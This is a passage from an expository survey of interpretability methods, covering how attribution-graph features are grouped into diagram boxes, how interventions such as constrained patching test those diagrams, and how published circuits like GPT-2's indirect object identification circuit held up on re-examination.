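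Nobody can list every possible input for most other subjects. The researchers ask how much worse their labels must be for "dozens of gradations of refusal features". They think labels such as "unknown entity" and "harmful request" probably combine features that do different jobs at different depths in the model. They also consider their interpretations much too coarse to explain exactly when features are active. One known cause is that a specific feature can take over cases from a general one, leaving, for example, a feature for US cities except New York and Los Angeles. The label "US cities" would fit almost every excerpt a researcher read but would be wrong about those two cities.

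### What one arrow can stand for

Once the boxes exist, Ameisen and colleagues calculate the strength of the arrow from a source box S to a target box T as a weighted average:

arrow(S → T) = Σₜ [ f(t) × Σₛ A′(t, s) ] / Σₜ f(t)

Here t runs over the features in the target box and s over those in the source box. A′(t, s) is the input that t receives from s, probably expressed as a share of t's total input, like the entries of the matrix A used in pruning. The weight f(t), which the researchers write as frac_external, is, judging by its name, the fraction of t's input that comes from outside t's own box.

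The inner sum adds up everything that one target feature receives from the source box. The outer sum averages this over the target box, giving more weight to features that depend on input from outside the box. A feature that gets most of its input from other members of its box counts for less because it is largely passing on a signal that has already arrived there.

Suppose the target box has two features. All of t1's input comes from outside the box, so its weight is 1.0, while half of t2's does, so its weight is 0.5. If the source box supplies 0.6 of t1's input and none of t2's, the arrow is

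(1.0 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0) / (1.0 + 0.5) = 0.4

If the source box supplies 0.4 of the input to each feature, the arrow is

(1.0 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.4) / (1.0 + 0.5) = 0.4

The two arrows would look identical, so a reader could not tell from the arrow which case it represents. In the first case, the source box acts directly on t1 alone, and the signal can reach t2 only through t1. In the second, the source box acts directly on both features. If a researcher silenced the source box while holding t1 at its original activity, t2 would change in the second case but not in the first, assuming there was no further route outside the box.

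The average also depends on which features people put in the box. If a researcher moved t2 elsewhere, the arrow to t1 would be 0.6 in the first case and would stay at 0.4 in the second.

Opposite effects can also cancel out if A′ keeps the signs of the edges. If one feature in a box contributes +0.3 to a target and another contributes −0.3, the arrow from the box to that target has a weight of zero, although both features act on it. This is a good reason to group features that push in the same direction. Signs matter in the Michael Jordan graph, for example, where features related to basketball promote the answer "basketball" and suppress "football".

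The formula gives a value for every pair of boxes, but a schematic can leave out some boxes and paths. In the multiple-choice example about World War II, the researchers left out a direct path from the letter "B" in the question and a path through features that promote saying "B". They mention both paths in the text and say they omitted them for simplicity.

### "Boring" features and the missing score

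Many of the schematics show only what Ameisen and colleagues believe to be the "most noteworthy components" of a pruned graph. The researchers chose not to measure how much of the model's behaviour these components account for, because the schematics often leave out the obvious but necessary features, which the researchers call "boring".

Leaving the box for "this is a maths problem" out of a diagram of 36 + 59 would lower its sufficiency score, but the diagram could still show what most readers want to know, which is how the model gets to 95. Leaving out a second method of adding would also lower the score, and that omission would matter a great deal. If a paper gives neither a score nor a list of what was omitted, readers can't tell which kind of diagram they have.

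Simplified diagrams can be scored. Birardi and Paulo (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, report scores for a hand-made selection of features for the Dallas prompt on Gemma-2-2B. The selection is on Neuronpedia, a website for sharing and inspecting such graphs, and has 21 features in five named boxes. When everything outside the boxes is counted as unexplained, its completeness score is 0.70 and its replacement score is 0.30. The replacement score means that only 30% of the influence on the output can be traced from the prompt to the answer through the features in the diagram.

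The score of 0.30 shows how much readers have to take on trust, but not that the diagram is wrong or whether the missing influence is boring. A second score, for all the features in the graph together, would narrow this down. If that score were 0.60, error nodes would account for 0.40 of the influence, and another 0.30 would pass through features that the annotator left out.

Separating the boring features from the rest is harder. Ameisen and colleagues suggest one possible approach, setting aside the features that are present on every prompt in a family of similar prompts. For addition, this would remove "this is a maths problem", as intended. For questions about state capitals, however, it would also remove any "say a capital" features that are active throughout, and "say a capital" is one of the six boxes in the Dallas diagram. If the prompts instead asked for different facts about the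 state containing Dallas, such as its capital, governor and largest city, this approach could remove the Texas features too.

What counts as boring therefore depends on the comparison. "Say a capital" helps explain why the model says "Austin" rather than "Texas", but not why it says "Austin" rather than "Sacramento". The researchers' reason is a good one for not treating a low score as a failure, but a poor one for not reporting the score, particularly since they report completeness for the pruned graphs from which they draw the schematics.

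### Grouping by response and by role

Three pipelines from 2025 and 2026 automate the grouping, each using different evidence that features are similar. Birardi and Paulo's pipeline groups features by how they respond to new prompts. A language model writes a few short "probes" about the concepts in the original prompt, such as "A state in the United States is Texas". The pipeline then uses fixed thresholds to assign each feature one of four roles: responding to one particular word, responding to a small family of related words, responding more diffusely to a relation such as containment, or promoting an upcoming word. Features with the same role and name go into the same box.

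The probes can correct a first impression. One feature is active on "is" at the end of the Dallas prompt, and someone who saw only that prompt might think it detects the word "is". On the probes, it is active on several different function words, most strongly on a "the" directly before "capital". The pipeline names it "Say (capital)".

For the Dallas prompt, the pipeline put 458 features into eight boxes, with a completeness score of 0.83 and a replacement score of 0.53. Both scores are higher than those of the 21 features chosen by hand, but this is not evidence of better grouping. The scores depend only on which features are included in the boxes, so shuffling the 458 features among the eight boxes at random would not change them.

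*Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, an earlier post about the method, relied on these graph scores and on stability across prompts, and left causal tests for later. Birardi and Paulo have since run such tests. They suppress the features in the boxes for one state, amplify those in the boxes for another, and check whether the model names the second state's capital. With Texas as the second state and each of the other 49 states as the first, the answer changed to Austin in 40 cases using the automated boxes and in 38 using the human ones. It never changed to Austin with random sets of features, and did so in at most 6 cases with sets of the most influential features, chosen without regard to their labels.

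A human annotation existed only for the Dallas graph, so even the "human" runs used features from the automated pipeline for the starting state, which makes the comparison with people less direct. Still, a small set of features chosen by hand did about as well as a much larger automatic one. Strongly amplifying a set of features can evidently redirect an answer even when the set's replacement score is only 0.30.

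The automated boxes worked less well on some other subjects. The success rate was 72.8% over all pairs of states and 77.8% for naming the author of a book from a character, but 41.7% for the founders of companies that make certain products and 18.9% for the first names of painters. These are best-case rates, because the researchers tried several combinations of boxes for each pair and searched for a strength that worked. Random sets given the same advantages succeeded at most 7.6% of the time.

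In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) group units by their role in the computation. Their units are the MLP neurons of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct rather than transcoder features. For each neuron, they record how much each prompt token contributed to its activity and how much the neuron contributed to each candidate output. They had found that nearby tokens are often a poor guide to what a neuron does. The eight preceding tokens explained a neuron's activity well only in the first three layers.

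Two neurons then get one similarity, a, for their inputs and another, c, for their effects on the output. The pipeline sets negative values to zero and combines the two as

similarity = 2ac / (a + c)

The method averages the result over the prompts on which both neurons appear. If two neurons have very similar inputs (a = 0.9) but opposite effects (c = 0), their combined similarity is 0. An ordinary average would be 0.45, which might put them in the same group. Arora and colleagues report that such pairs are common. A standard clustering algorithm groups the neurons by these similarities, but a person chooses the number of groups.

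On questions about state capitals, with 16 groups, only 0.1% of the pairs of neurons within a group had entirely opposite effects on the output. With k-means, a simpler clustering method applied to the same information, the figure was 14.4%. But the groups were not well separated. Their silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how much better members fit their own group than the nearest alternative, was 0.07 with 16 groups and 0.19 with 64, so many neurons would fit almost as well in a neighbouring group. Drawing the groups as separate boxes in a schematic therefore suggests clearer divisions than exist among the neurons, at least in this case.

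The same paper compares labels written by people and by language models for eight groups from the capitals task. A model uses each label to predict how strongly tokens affect the group, or how the group affects the output, and the label's score is the correlation between the predictions and the true values. For inputs, people averaged 0.78 and the models 0.77. For effects on the output, people averaged 0.65 and the models 0.81, though the pipeline favours the models by keeping the best-scoring of several candidate labels. The human label for the "state" group scored 0.93 for inputs but only 0.48 for effects. A label can therefore describe very well what activates a group but poorly describe the group's effects, which are what the arrows leading out of its box represent.

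### Sorting features by their descriptions

The simplest of the three pipelines, from *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026), uses a language model to group the features. GPT-5 mini first writes a short description of each feature from five excerpts and the tokens the feature promotes or suppresses. It then proposes groups for the 50 most influential features, assigns the rest in batches, and finally merges, renames or drops groups. This costs about 5 to 60 cents per graph, depending on the number of features. A person needs one to two hours to do the same work.

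The researchers compared the results with 15 graphs of Gemma-2-2B that people had annotated as reference examples for an open-source tracing tool. They tested readability in two ways. In feature detection, a language model reads a description of a box and picks which of ten feature descriptions belongs to that box. In text detection, it picks which five of ten excerpts activate features in the box. Guessing would score 10% on feature detection and 50% on text detection.

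| Grouping | Features grouped | Boxes | Feature detection | Text detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 33.7 | 6.6 | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| Pipeline, top 50 features | 26.9 | 7.1 | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| Pipeline, top 100 features | 48.5 | 7.1 | 83.1% | 82.1% |
| Pipeline, all features | 207.5 | 8.3 | 93.4% | 83.2% |
| Random groups | – | – | 22.1% | 54.7% |

People and the pipeline score almost the same on text detection. The pipeline scores much higher on feature detection, but that test favours it. The pipeline groups features by their written descriptions, and the test measures whether those same descriptions fit together. People may have grouped features for other reasons, such as similar edges. The test also takes its wrong options from ungrouped features in the same graph. People grouped about 34 of several hundred features, so the rest probably included many that would have fit their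 groups. The full pipeline grouped more than 200, and most of the rest were features it had classified as irrelevant, which are easier to rule out.

Patel and colleagues also ran the pipeline on 100 questions like the Dallas one, half about US states and half about countries. It produced a box for the intermediate state or country in 97 of them. In two others, the graph contained features for the intermediate state or country, but the pipeline had not grouped them. In the last one, the pruned graph contained no such features. Doubling the activity of the intermediate boxes raised the probability of the correct answer, and switching them off lowered it.

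This is good evidence that Gemma-2-2B represents the intermediate place on nearly all such questions and makes some use of it. But a shortcut like the one in the Dallas example could also contribute to the answers, so this is not evidence that the model answers in two steps 97% of the time. The researchers also found intermediate boxes, with the same effects, on questions that the model got wrong, so the box doesn't guarantee a correct answer.

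The pipeline did worse on arithmetic, where its labels were too coarse to capture the structure found in earlier research. Ameisen and colleagues had a similar problem when they labelled addition features from excerpts. A box labelled "numbers" would be accurate and easy to read, but it would not explain how a model adds.

Even when grouping is automated, someone has to decide which features are uninteresting. In this pipeline, that decision is written into the instructions for GPT-5 mini. It is instructed to produce a graph that "highlights the main intent and meaning of the prompt", to leave grammatical features ungrouped in nearly all cases, and to prefer groups that feel connected to at least one other group. These instructions are sensible for making a readable figure, but they also make it coherent and on topic, so its tidiness is not a finding about the model. One of the 15 reference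 prompts is "The keys on the cabinet", which the model should continue with "are". The computation of interest there is grammatical, so it will appear in the figure only if GPT-5 mini treats the prompt as an exception. An advantage over human judgement is that the instructions are public, so anyone can change them, rerun the pipeline and see which groups appear or disappear.

When annotation takes little effort, researchers can also search many graphs for interesting ones. Patel and colleagues annotated graphs for 1,000 Wikipedia passages, used a language model to rate how interesting the graphs were, examined ten by hand and presented two. In one, Gemma-2-2B continues "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork", and features related to rivers are active although the passage does not mention water. The researchers suggest that the model is planning ahead to a river's name. As with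 the published case studies, readers cannot tell from the diagram alone how it was selected.

### Readable boxes and causal accuracy

A high readability score means that a description fits the members of a box, but the members may still do different things. Suppose two features are active on text about Texas, but one promotes "Austin" and the other suppresses it. Their descriptions could be nearly identical, and a "Texas" box containing both would do well on either of the tests Patel and colleagues used. Yet the arrow from that box to "Austin" would misrepresent at least one of the features.

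The feature that activates more strongly on "synergy" than on Michael Jordan would make its box harder to recognise from excerpts, because many of them would have nothing to do with celebrities. But the feature still belongs in the box if it promotes basketball on the Michael Jordan prompt.

Heap and colleagues, cited by Birardi and Paulo, found that automated readability scores for individual features can be similar for trained models and models with random weights. A random network has learned nothing about Texas or basketball, so a score that barely differs between the two can't confirm that a feature is part of a learned mechanism. The scores also don't depend on the arrows, so reversing every arrow in a diagram would leave them unchanged.

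## Testing a diagram by changing the model's activity

Researchers compute attribution graphs from a replacement model, so the boxes and arrows are hypotheses about the original model. They test these hypotheses with interventions, in which they change the activity of chosen features in the original model and measure the effects. How much a successful intervention supports a hypothesis depends on how strongly they changed the features, at which layers, and whether the test could have given a different result.

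### Testing the Dallas diagram

If the arrow from "Dallas" to "Texas" is right, suppressing the Dallas features should weaken the Texas ones. The diagram has no arrow from "Dallas" to "say a capital", so that group should stay about as active as before. Lindsey and colleagues tested such predictions on Claude 3.5 Haiku by suppressing one group at a time, then measuring the other groups and the model's answer. They had chosen the labels and groups beforehand, so they could not redraw the boxes to fit the results.

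Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" largely unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left "Texas" largely unchanged. Suppressing "say a capital" made the model continue with something that was not a capital. The groups that stayed the same are as informative as those that changed, because a large enough disturbance almost anywhere in the model would probably make "Austin" less likely, but it would be unlikely to leave unchanged just the groups that the diagram doesn't connect to the suppressed one.

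The researchers then tested the intermediate step by swapping one state for another. On the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features they had found on the Oakland prompt. The model answered "Sacramento", although the prompt still said "Dallas". This is better evidence than suppression alone, because many kinds of damage could stop the model from saying "Austin", but few would make it name California's capital. Similar swaps worked for other places, though the features for places that are not US states had to be activated more strongly. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that those features fit less naturally into the mechanism active on this prompt.

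The swap shows that the state features can determine the answer, but not how much they contributed before anyone changed them. Whether the shortcut from "Dallas" normally supplies a tenth of the support for "Austin" or half of it, a strong enough injection could outweigh it.

### Testing the addition diagram

In the diagram for 36 + 59, one pathway computes the last digit of the sum and others estimate its size. Ameisen and colleagues tested the diagram on Claude 3.5 Haiku by setting each group of features to the negative of its normal activity.

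Suppressing "_6", the features for a number ending in 6, weakened the whole last-digit pathway, including the lookup features for 6 and 9 and the features for sums ending in 5. Features for a sum of about 92 stayed mostly intact, and the model confidently answered 98 instead of 95. Suppressing the features for the rough size of either number weakened the size pathway but left the last digit unchanged. Both results support drawing the two pathways separately.

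The model may have answered 98 because, with the 6 suppressed, it added the 9 to itself, and 9 + 9 = 18. By the same reasoning, suppressing "_9" should give 6 + 6 = 12 and so an answer of 92, but the model answered 91. The first test alone would have made the doubling explanation look much better supported than it is. Ameisen and colleagues caution against reading much into such "numerology". In both tests the tens digit stayed the same and the last digit changed, as the diagram implies, but the diagram does not imply any particular wrong digit.

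These tests also do not establish how the original model organises addition. Other researchers have found evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them by trigonometry, whereas attribution graphs of the same task show lookup features. In their joint review, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues say that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structures, breaking one continuous shape into many separate features. Suppressing one of those features could still change the answer in a sensible way. The interventions are therefore good evidence that the features affect the sum, but much weaker evidence that the model adds by looking up cases in a table.

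### How constrained patching works

A cross-layer feature is awkward to change because it writes to many layers. Adding or subtracting its output at every layer while the model runs can count the same effect twice. In the original model, what happens at layer 2 may cause part of what happens at layer 3, so changing layer 2 would already change layer 3, even without the separate change made there.

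Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with a method they call constrained patching:

1. Run the model normally on the prompt and record its attention patterns and the output of each MLP.
2. Choose the features to change, a multiplier M for their activity, and a range of layers. The last layer in the range is the intervention layer.
3. Calculate a new output for every MLP in the range, using the recorded values.
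4. Run the model with those MLP outputs held at their new values and all attention patterns held at their recorded ones. After the intervention layer, let the MLPs respond normally.
5. Compare the later features and the model's answer with those of the normal run.

For a single feature, the new output in step 3 is

new output at layer ℓ = recorded output + (M − 1) × a × dₗ

where a is the feature's normal activity and dₗ is the vector it writes at layer ℓ. If M is 0, this removes the feature's contribution. If M is −1, it subtracts the contribution twice, so that the feature pushes just as hard in the opposite direction.

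This method can hardly fail to confirm a direct arrow. Suppose the edge from a source feature to its target has a weight of 2. Setting M to −1 changes the target's input by (−1 − 1) × 2 = −4, provided the range covers the layers through which the source reaches the target. The researchers used the same vectors and the same fixed attention to calculate the edge and to make the change, so the arithmetic guarantees the response the diagram shows. Ameisen and colleagues say that direct interactions are "nearly forced to be confirmed", and that confirmation is guaranteed when the intervention layer is the one at which the target reads its input.

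Strong edges can pass such tests easily, as results from a related method show. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) traces features across whole turns of a conversation. The researchers tested the 40 strongest edges in each graph for 300 conversations and three types of feature, making 36,000 interventions in all. Each time, they pushed the source feature slightly and measured the effect on the target's input. The sign of the effect matched the sign of the edge about 100% of the time overall, and at least 95% of the time in every graph. This is a useful check that the edges were calculated correctly. But the edge weight and the test probably measure almost the same thing, so their agreement adds little evidence that a longer pathway exists.

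Suppose that feature A promotes B, B promotes C, and C promotes the answer. If researchers suppress A and end the range at the layer where B reads its input, B must fall, so the informative results are the effects on C and the answer. These depend on the original model's MLPs, which can change in response from that point on. C and the answer may not fall as predicted, either because mechanisms missing from the graph overwhelm the effect or because the original model does not use the step from B to C at all.

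The same applies to the Dallas tests. When researchers suppress "Dallas", the fall in "Texas" may be partly or entirely guaranteed, depending on the layer where they intervene. The change in the model's answer is not guaranteed, which is why Lindsey and colleagues regard effects on the output as the most important validation. A figure that marks every arrow as confirmed, without giving the intervention layer, would mix results that were nearly certain in advance with real tests.

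Constrained patching also overwrites some of the effects it is meant to reveal. If the range runs from layer 1 to layer 5, changing a layer-1 feature can alter a layer-3 feature, but the altered feature can't influence the MLP outputs at layers 4 and 5 because the researchers have already fixed them. A longer range therefore includes more of what the source feature writes but leaves fewer layers in which indirect effects can appear. In the acronym example, the "Analytics" features act mostly through groups at layer 13 and beyond, so Ameisen and colleagues expected the effect of suppressing them to level off before layer 13 and then shrink as the range extended to those groups.

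An alternative, iterative patching, recalculates the features at each layer in the range and so includes indirect effects there. But it calculates those effects with the replacement model, whose accuracy the test is supposed to check, and that model's errors accumulate with each recalculation.

Both the graph and the test hold the model's attention fixed. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that "National" affects the acronym mainly by changing where the model attends. If so, suppressing "National" in the test would show little effect, as the graph does, because both leave out changes in attention.

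### Strength, layer and grouping

Researchers also choose how much to change the features' activity. Setting features to zero often changes the model's answer too little, so Ameisen and colleagues usually set them to negative multiples of their normal activity. When they add features that were not active on the prompt, they often use values well above the features' typical activity. They suspect they need such large changes because the features capture only part of each mechanism, and the rest keeps working when the features are set to zero.

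A weak effect can mean that a box in the diagram matters little. In the acronym diagram, reversing the "say _A" group had only a minor effect on the answer, while setting it to −5 times its normal activity had a clear one. The researchers attribute the minor effect partly to the group's size, a single feature, and partly to its indirect route to the output. The result at −5 shows that the feature can affect the answer when pushed far outside its normal range, but it is poor evidence that the feature contributes much on an ordinary run.

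Testing several strengths helps to separate a specific effect from general damage. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies circuit tracing to image generators, where damage is easy to see. The researchers changed features for "left" and "right" on prompts asking for a red object on the left. At a strength of 3, the composition stayed the same in 98.8% of images. At 10, the red object moved to the right half in 85% of them. Of the 80 images generated at 30, 59 were unrecognisable. The result at 10 is good evidence that the features affect position, but testing only at 30 would have shown mainly that the model can break.

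Researchers also choose the layers at which to intervene. For each group of features in the acronym diagram, Ameisen and colleagues tried different ranges of layers and reported the one that suppressed the answer most. This is reasonable for finding where a feature acts, but the largest of several measurements will usually overstate the typical effect, and even an irrelevant group will suppress the answer more at some layers than at others. A fair comparison would allow control features the same number of attempts, as Birardi and Paulo did with random sets in their tests of automated groupings.

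Perturbing a group of features tests only their combined effect. If a box contains six features and only one of them produces the effect, suppressing the whole box will still have the predicted result, and the test won't show that the other five are irrelevant. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their validation is "very coarse", because they usually change several features at once and check only whether other groups and outputs move in the expected direction. The graph implies a specific size of effect for every pair of features, and their case studies leave most of those predictions untested.

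Good controls can make up for some of this freedom. In the rhyming couplet that ends in "rabbit", Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the features for "rabbit" and "habit" and injected one for "green", repeating the change at different tokens. The change affected the final word only when made at the line break, where the planning features are active. If a strong intervention had changed the rhyme no matter which token it was applied to, the experiment would have been weak evidence of planning.

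*DifFRACT* includes a different kind of control. Suppressing one feature for reflections often removed or weakened the reflection in an image, but suppressing two other features from the same layer just as strongly left all 85 test images unchanged. Those two ranked far lower in the graph, with about 1% of the first feature's direct contribution, so the result supports both the graph's ranking and the reflection feature's label.

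### Checks across many features

Case studies test pathways that researchers found interesting. To test the graphs more generally, Ameisen and colleagues took 20 prompts, suppressed every feature in each graph one at a time, and recorded the effect on every later feature. They compared these effects with the graph's influence scores for the same pairs of features. The Spearman correlation, which measures how well two rankings agree on a scale from −1 to 1, averaged 0.72.

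A correlation of 0.72 means that features with a high influence score usually had large effects, and the researchers found few clear exceptions. It doesn't mean that 72% of arrows are correct. Like the influence scores, the check ignores signs, so it can't confirm whether an arrow promotes or suppresses its target. The researchers changed each feature over a range of layers ending two after its own. For targets within that range, direct effects must agree with the graph, which probably raises the correlation somewhat.

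A related test on the same 20 prompts compared how well different measures predict the change in output when a feature is removed. The influence score predicted it best, followed by the strength of the feature's direct edge to the output, then the feature's activity. This supports using influence to decide which nodes to prune.

*DifFRACT* repeats the feature-to-feature test on a version of the image generator FLUX.1, with 86 target features from its own case studies. For each target, the researchers suppressed the 30 most influential features in its graph, one at a time, and measured the effect on the other 29. The average correlation was 0.68 for graphs of features that process the image and 0.55 for those that process the text. Correlations for individual graphs ranged from 0.32 to 0.90, so an average is a poor guide to whether a particular diagram can be trusted.

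The strongest links were the most reliable. Among pairs with low or moderate influence, two with similar scores could have actual effects that differed tenfold or more. A diagram that shows only the strongest arrows is therefore more reliable about the arrows it includes than about its implication that the omitted ones are weaker.

Ameisen and colleagues also compared the replacement model with the original directly. They made the same change in both versions of the 18-layer model, holding error nodes and attention fixed, and measured how each version's internal activity changed at every later layer. One layer after the change, the cosine similarity between the two responses was about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The normalised squared error was about 0.4.

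These two figures are consistent with each other. If two responses have a cosine similarity of 0.8, then even after rescaling one to fit the other as closely as possible, the remaining squared error is

1 − 0.8² = 0.36

After one layer, most of the error is probably in the direction of the predicted response, and little is in its size. The errors compound over later layers. The direction gradually becomes less accurate, and the size can become wildly wrong, especially with larger transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues conclude that they can predict effects reasonably well a few layers after a change, but much less well many layers later. This is a reason to trust a short path in a schematic more than a long one, even when every arrow in the long one looks equally strong.

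These results are compatible with the success of the case studies because the two kinds of test have very different standards. A case study succeeds if the activity of a whole group falls when it should, at the layer with the largest effect. A replacement model could pass many such tests while getting the detailed response wrong.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* finds a much looser match for single MLPs. It compares Jacobians, tables of how much each output changes for a tiny change in each input. The Jacobians of a per-layer transcoder and the original MLP in the model Gemma 3 4B had a similarity of only about 0.3. Nearly all of this came from features that closely matched one of the model's own neurons, while the remaining features on their own reached about 0.05. The 0.3 figure isn't directly comparable with 0.8, because it covers every possible small change to the input of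 one layer, and the researchers did not test interventions. But it suggests that many features help a transcoder reproduce an MLP's output without reflecting how the MLP computes it.

### A replication on a known mechanism

Researchers can also run the method on a behaviour that others have already explained by different means. Given text such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", the small model GPT-2 should continue with a number above 11. Hanna, Liu and Variengien showed in 2023 that certain MLP neurons work together to suppress earlier years and promote later ones. For *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder on GPT-2 and traced this prompt. They then varied the first year and calculated how strongly each selected feature promoted each possible answer.

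The graph did recover relevant features. The most influential group promoted large numbers and suppressed small ones, without the laborious experiments that the original study had needed. But the features looked different from the neurons in that study, whose effects depended clearly on the first year:

- The top-ranked feature for the answer "18" promoted large numbers, particularly those above 60, almost regardless of the first year. It would promote 62 even after 90.
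- Another feature contributed only when the first year was between 6 and 14, and a third only when it was exactly 11. These look more like special cases than a general comparison.
- One feature, ranked 14th of 137, did the reverse of the task, promoting small numbers and suppressing large ones.
- Another promoted even numbers after odd ones, which is irrelevant to whether a year is later.

A schematic with a single "greater than 11" box would describe the combined result fairly but hide these differences. It would also suggest that the model makes one comparison, when the graph shows many partial rules that add up to roughly the right answer.

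Goodfire selected the features using a single prompt, and its researchers think combining several might give a cleaner circuit with fewer distractions. The joint review suggests that the narrow features probably result from training transcoders to keep only a few features active. Goodfire's researchers did not intervene on the features, so their study can't show whether GPT-2 itself relies on such narrow rules. It does show that, even when the mechanism is already known, the method can identify it correctly in general and still give a misleading impression of its parts.

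### Matching tests to claims

No single intervention supports everything that readers may infer from a schematic. Each claim needs its own test:

| Claim | Test | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The model uses the features in this box | Suppress them, and compare with equally strong changes to other features | How much they contribute at normal activity |
| This arrow promotes, or suppresses, the next box | Change the first box and see whether the next one rises or falls, beyond the intervention layer | Whether there are further steps in between |
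| The boxes together are enough | Disable everything outside them and see whether the behaviour survives | Whether the model normally works this way |
| There is no other route | Disable the route shown and see whether any of the behaviour remains | Routes that the same change also disabled |

Missing steps between two boxes are a particular concern with cross-layer transcoders, because suppression can't reveal steps that were merged into one arrow. If the original model goes from A to B to C and the diagram shows only an arrow from A to C, suppressing A will still weaken C. To find the missing step, researchers would have to identify B by other means and hold it steady while changing A.

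Tests of sufficiency have a longer history in research on the model's own components. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding and evaluating circuits, describes the standard version, in which researchers replace every component outside the circuit with zero, an average value or a value from another input, and check whether the model still performs the task. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) applies a similar test to one MLP in the "greater than" task. The researchers switched off all but the top few transcoder features at that layer, and the model kept most of its performance.

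That result covers a single layer, with the rest of the model intact. Nobody has reported such a test for the schematics of Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the researchers who drew them chose not to measure sufficiency. Passing such a test would not establish how the model works. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* examines small circuits that other researchers had extracted from specially trained models. The circuits explained performance on narrow tasks, but the post presents evidence that they did not match the models' computations.

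The claim that no other routes exist is the hardest to test, because it concerns everything the diagram leaves out. An intervention that only partly works can reveal missing routes. In one *DifFRACT* experiment, an image generator drew objects such as ladybirds and pomegranates in red even when the prompt asked for another colour. Suppressing the main "red" feature fixed this in only a minority of images, because features tied to the objects kept restoring the red. Suppressing three of those other sources as well gave most images the requested colour. A diagram showing only the main feature would have described its effect correctly but misleadingly suggested that nothing else was involved.

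*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* reports a similar partial effect for arithmetic. Removing the contributions of a set of features in Llama 3.1 8B cut its accuracy on addition from 94.3% to 30.6%. The features are clearly important, but the model still got nearly a third of the sums right, so something else can also produce correct answers.

For the Dallas prompt, researchers could test the shortcut by suppressing the "Dallas" features while holding the "Texas" features at their normal activity. If "Austin" still became less likely, some of the influence of "Dallas" must reach the answer without passing through the "Texas" box. Measuring the drop at several suppression strengths would give a rough idea of how much the shortcut matters, which the swap to California can't do.

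## What re-examination of published circuits found

The indirect object identification circuit in OpenAI's GPT-2 small is the most studied circuit in any language model. Researchers have re-tested it with other measurements, harder inputs and rival circuits. The boxes in its diagram represent attention heads in the original model, so errors in a replacement model can't explain the problems researchers found. Researchers have also found several of the same problems in newer circuits.

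### The indirect object identification circuit

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) set out to explain how GPT-2 small completes sentences that mention two people and then repeat one of the names. In their example, Mary and John go to the store and John gives a drink to someone, so the model should continue with "Mary". The researchers measured performance by the logit difference, the model's score for the correct name minus its score for the other name. The difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, and the correct name scored higher in 99.3% of them.

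According to their explanation, the model finds the names, rules out any that occurs twice and outputs the one that is left. The circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, in seven groups:

- Duplicate token heads signal that "John" has occurred before.
- Previous token heads and induction heads, working together, produce the same signal by another route.
- S-inhibition heads use the signal to turn the attention of the name movers away from "John".
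- Name mover heads attend to "Mary" and raise its score.
- Negative name mover heads lower the score of the name they attend to, which works against the correct answer.
- Backup name mover heads take over when someone disables the name movers.

To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average over similar sentences that contained three unrelated names. The logit difference changed by 0.46, or 13% of the full model's 3.56, so they reported that the circuit achieves 87% of the model's performance. They left all the MLPs running. The model can't do the task without the MLPs after the first layer, so the 87% is the performance of the 26 heads together with every MLP, but the diagram shows only the heads.

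The paper also contains evidence that a high score on this test is not enough. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads scored about as well. When the researchers disabled all the name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, which is how they discovered the backup heads.

The researchers therefore added a harder test, called completeness. They removed the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model, then compared how the two performed. If the circuit contains everything relevant, the two should still perform alike. They did when the researchers removed random heads or a whole group. But when the researchers searched for the most damaging choice of heads, they found sets that left a gap of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the model's entire logit difference. They acknowledged that the circuit failed this version of the test, the hardest they ran.

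The main steps of the explanation did better. If the model relies on detecting which name is repeated, repeating the other name as well should cause errors. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", and GPT-2 small ranked the wrong name above the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the rate was 0.4%. They acknowledge that someone could have found this weakness without the circuit, but the circuit did predict it.

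Some of this detail gets lost when the circuit is summarized. A summary by GPT-5 in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) describes the S-inhibition heads as suppressing the score of the repeated name. In the original account, they change where the name movers attend, which then affects the score. A diagram based on GPT-5's summary would have an arrow going to the wrong place.

### How the score depends on the test

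The 87% figure depends on several choices that other researchers could reasonably have made differently. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) repeated the test while varying those choices in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*.

Wang and colleagues described a circuit of specific connections between heads but tested it by disabling whole heads. When Miller and colleagues disabled only the connections outside the circuit, the scores rose substantially. The version closest to the original hypothesis, which also followed the word positions in the diagram, had a median score well over 100%, meaning that the circuit's output favored the correct name more strongly than the full model's did. Scores fell when the researchers disabled components at every word position, and tended to fall when the replacement values came from one other sentence instead of an average.

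A circuit's score also depends on whether researchers average the logit differences before computing the percentage recovered, or compute a percentage for each sentence and average those. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 1 on two sentences, and the circuit has 3 and 2. Both pairs average 2.5, so the first method gives 100%. The second gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Wang and colleagues used the first method, which gives the lower figure on their data.

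Scores also varied widely between sentences. The middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few reached tens of thousands of percent, probably because the full model's logit difference on those sentences was close to zero. The circuit matches the model on average but often not on individual sentences, so its diagram is a poor guide to what the model did on any one of them.

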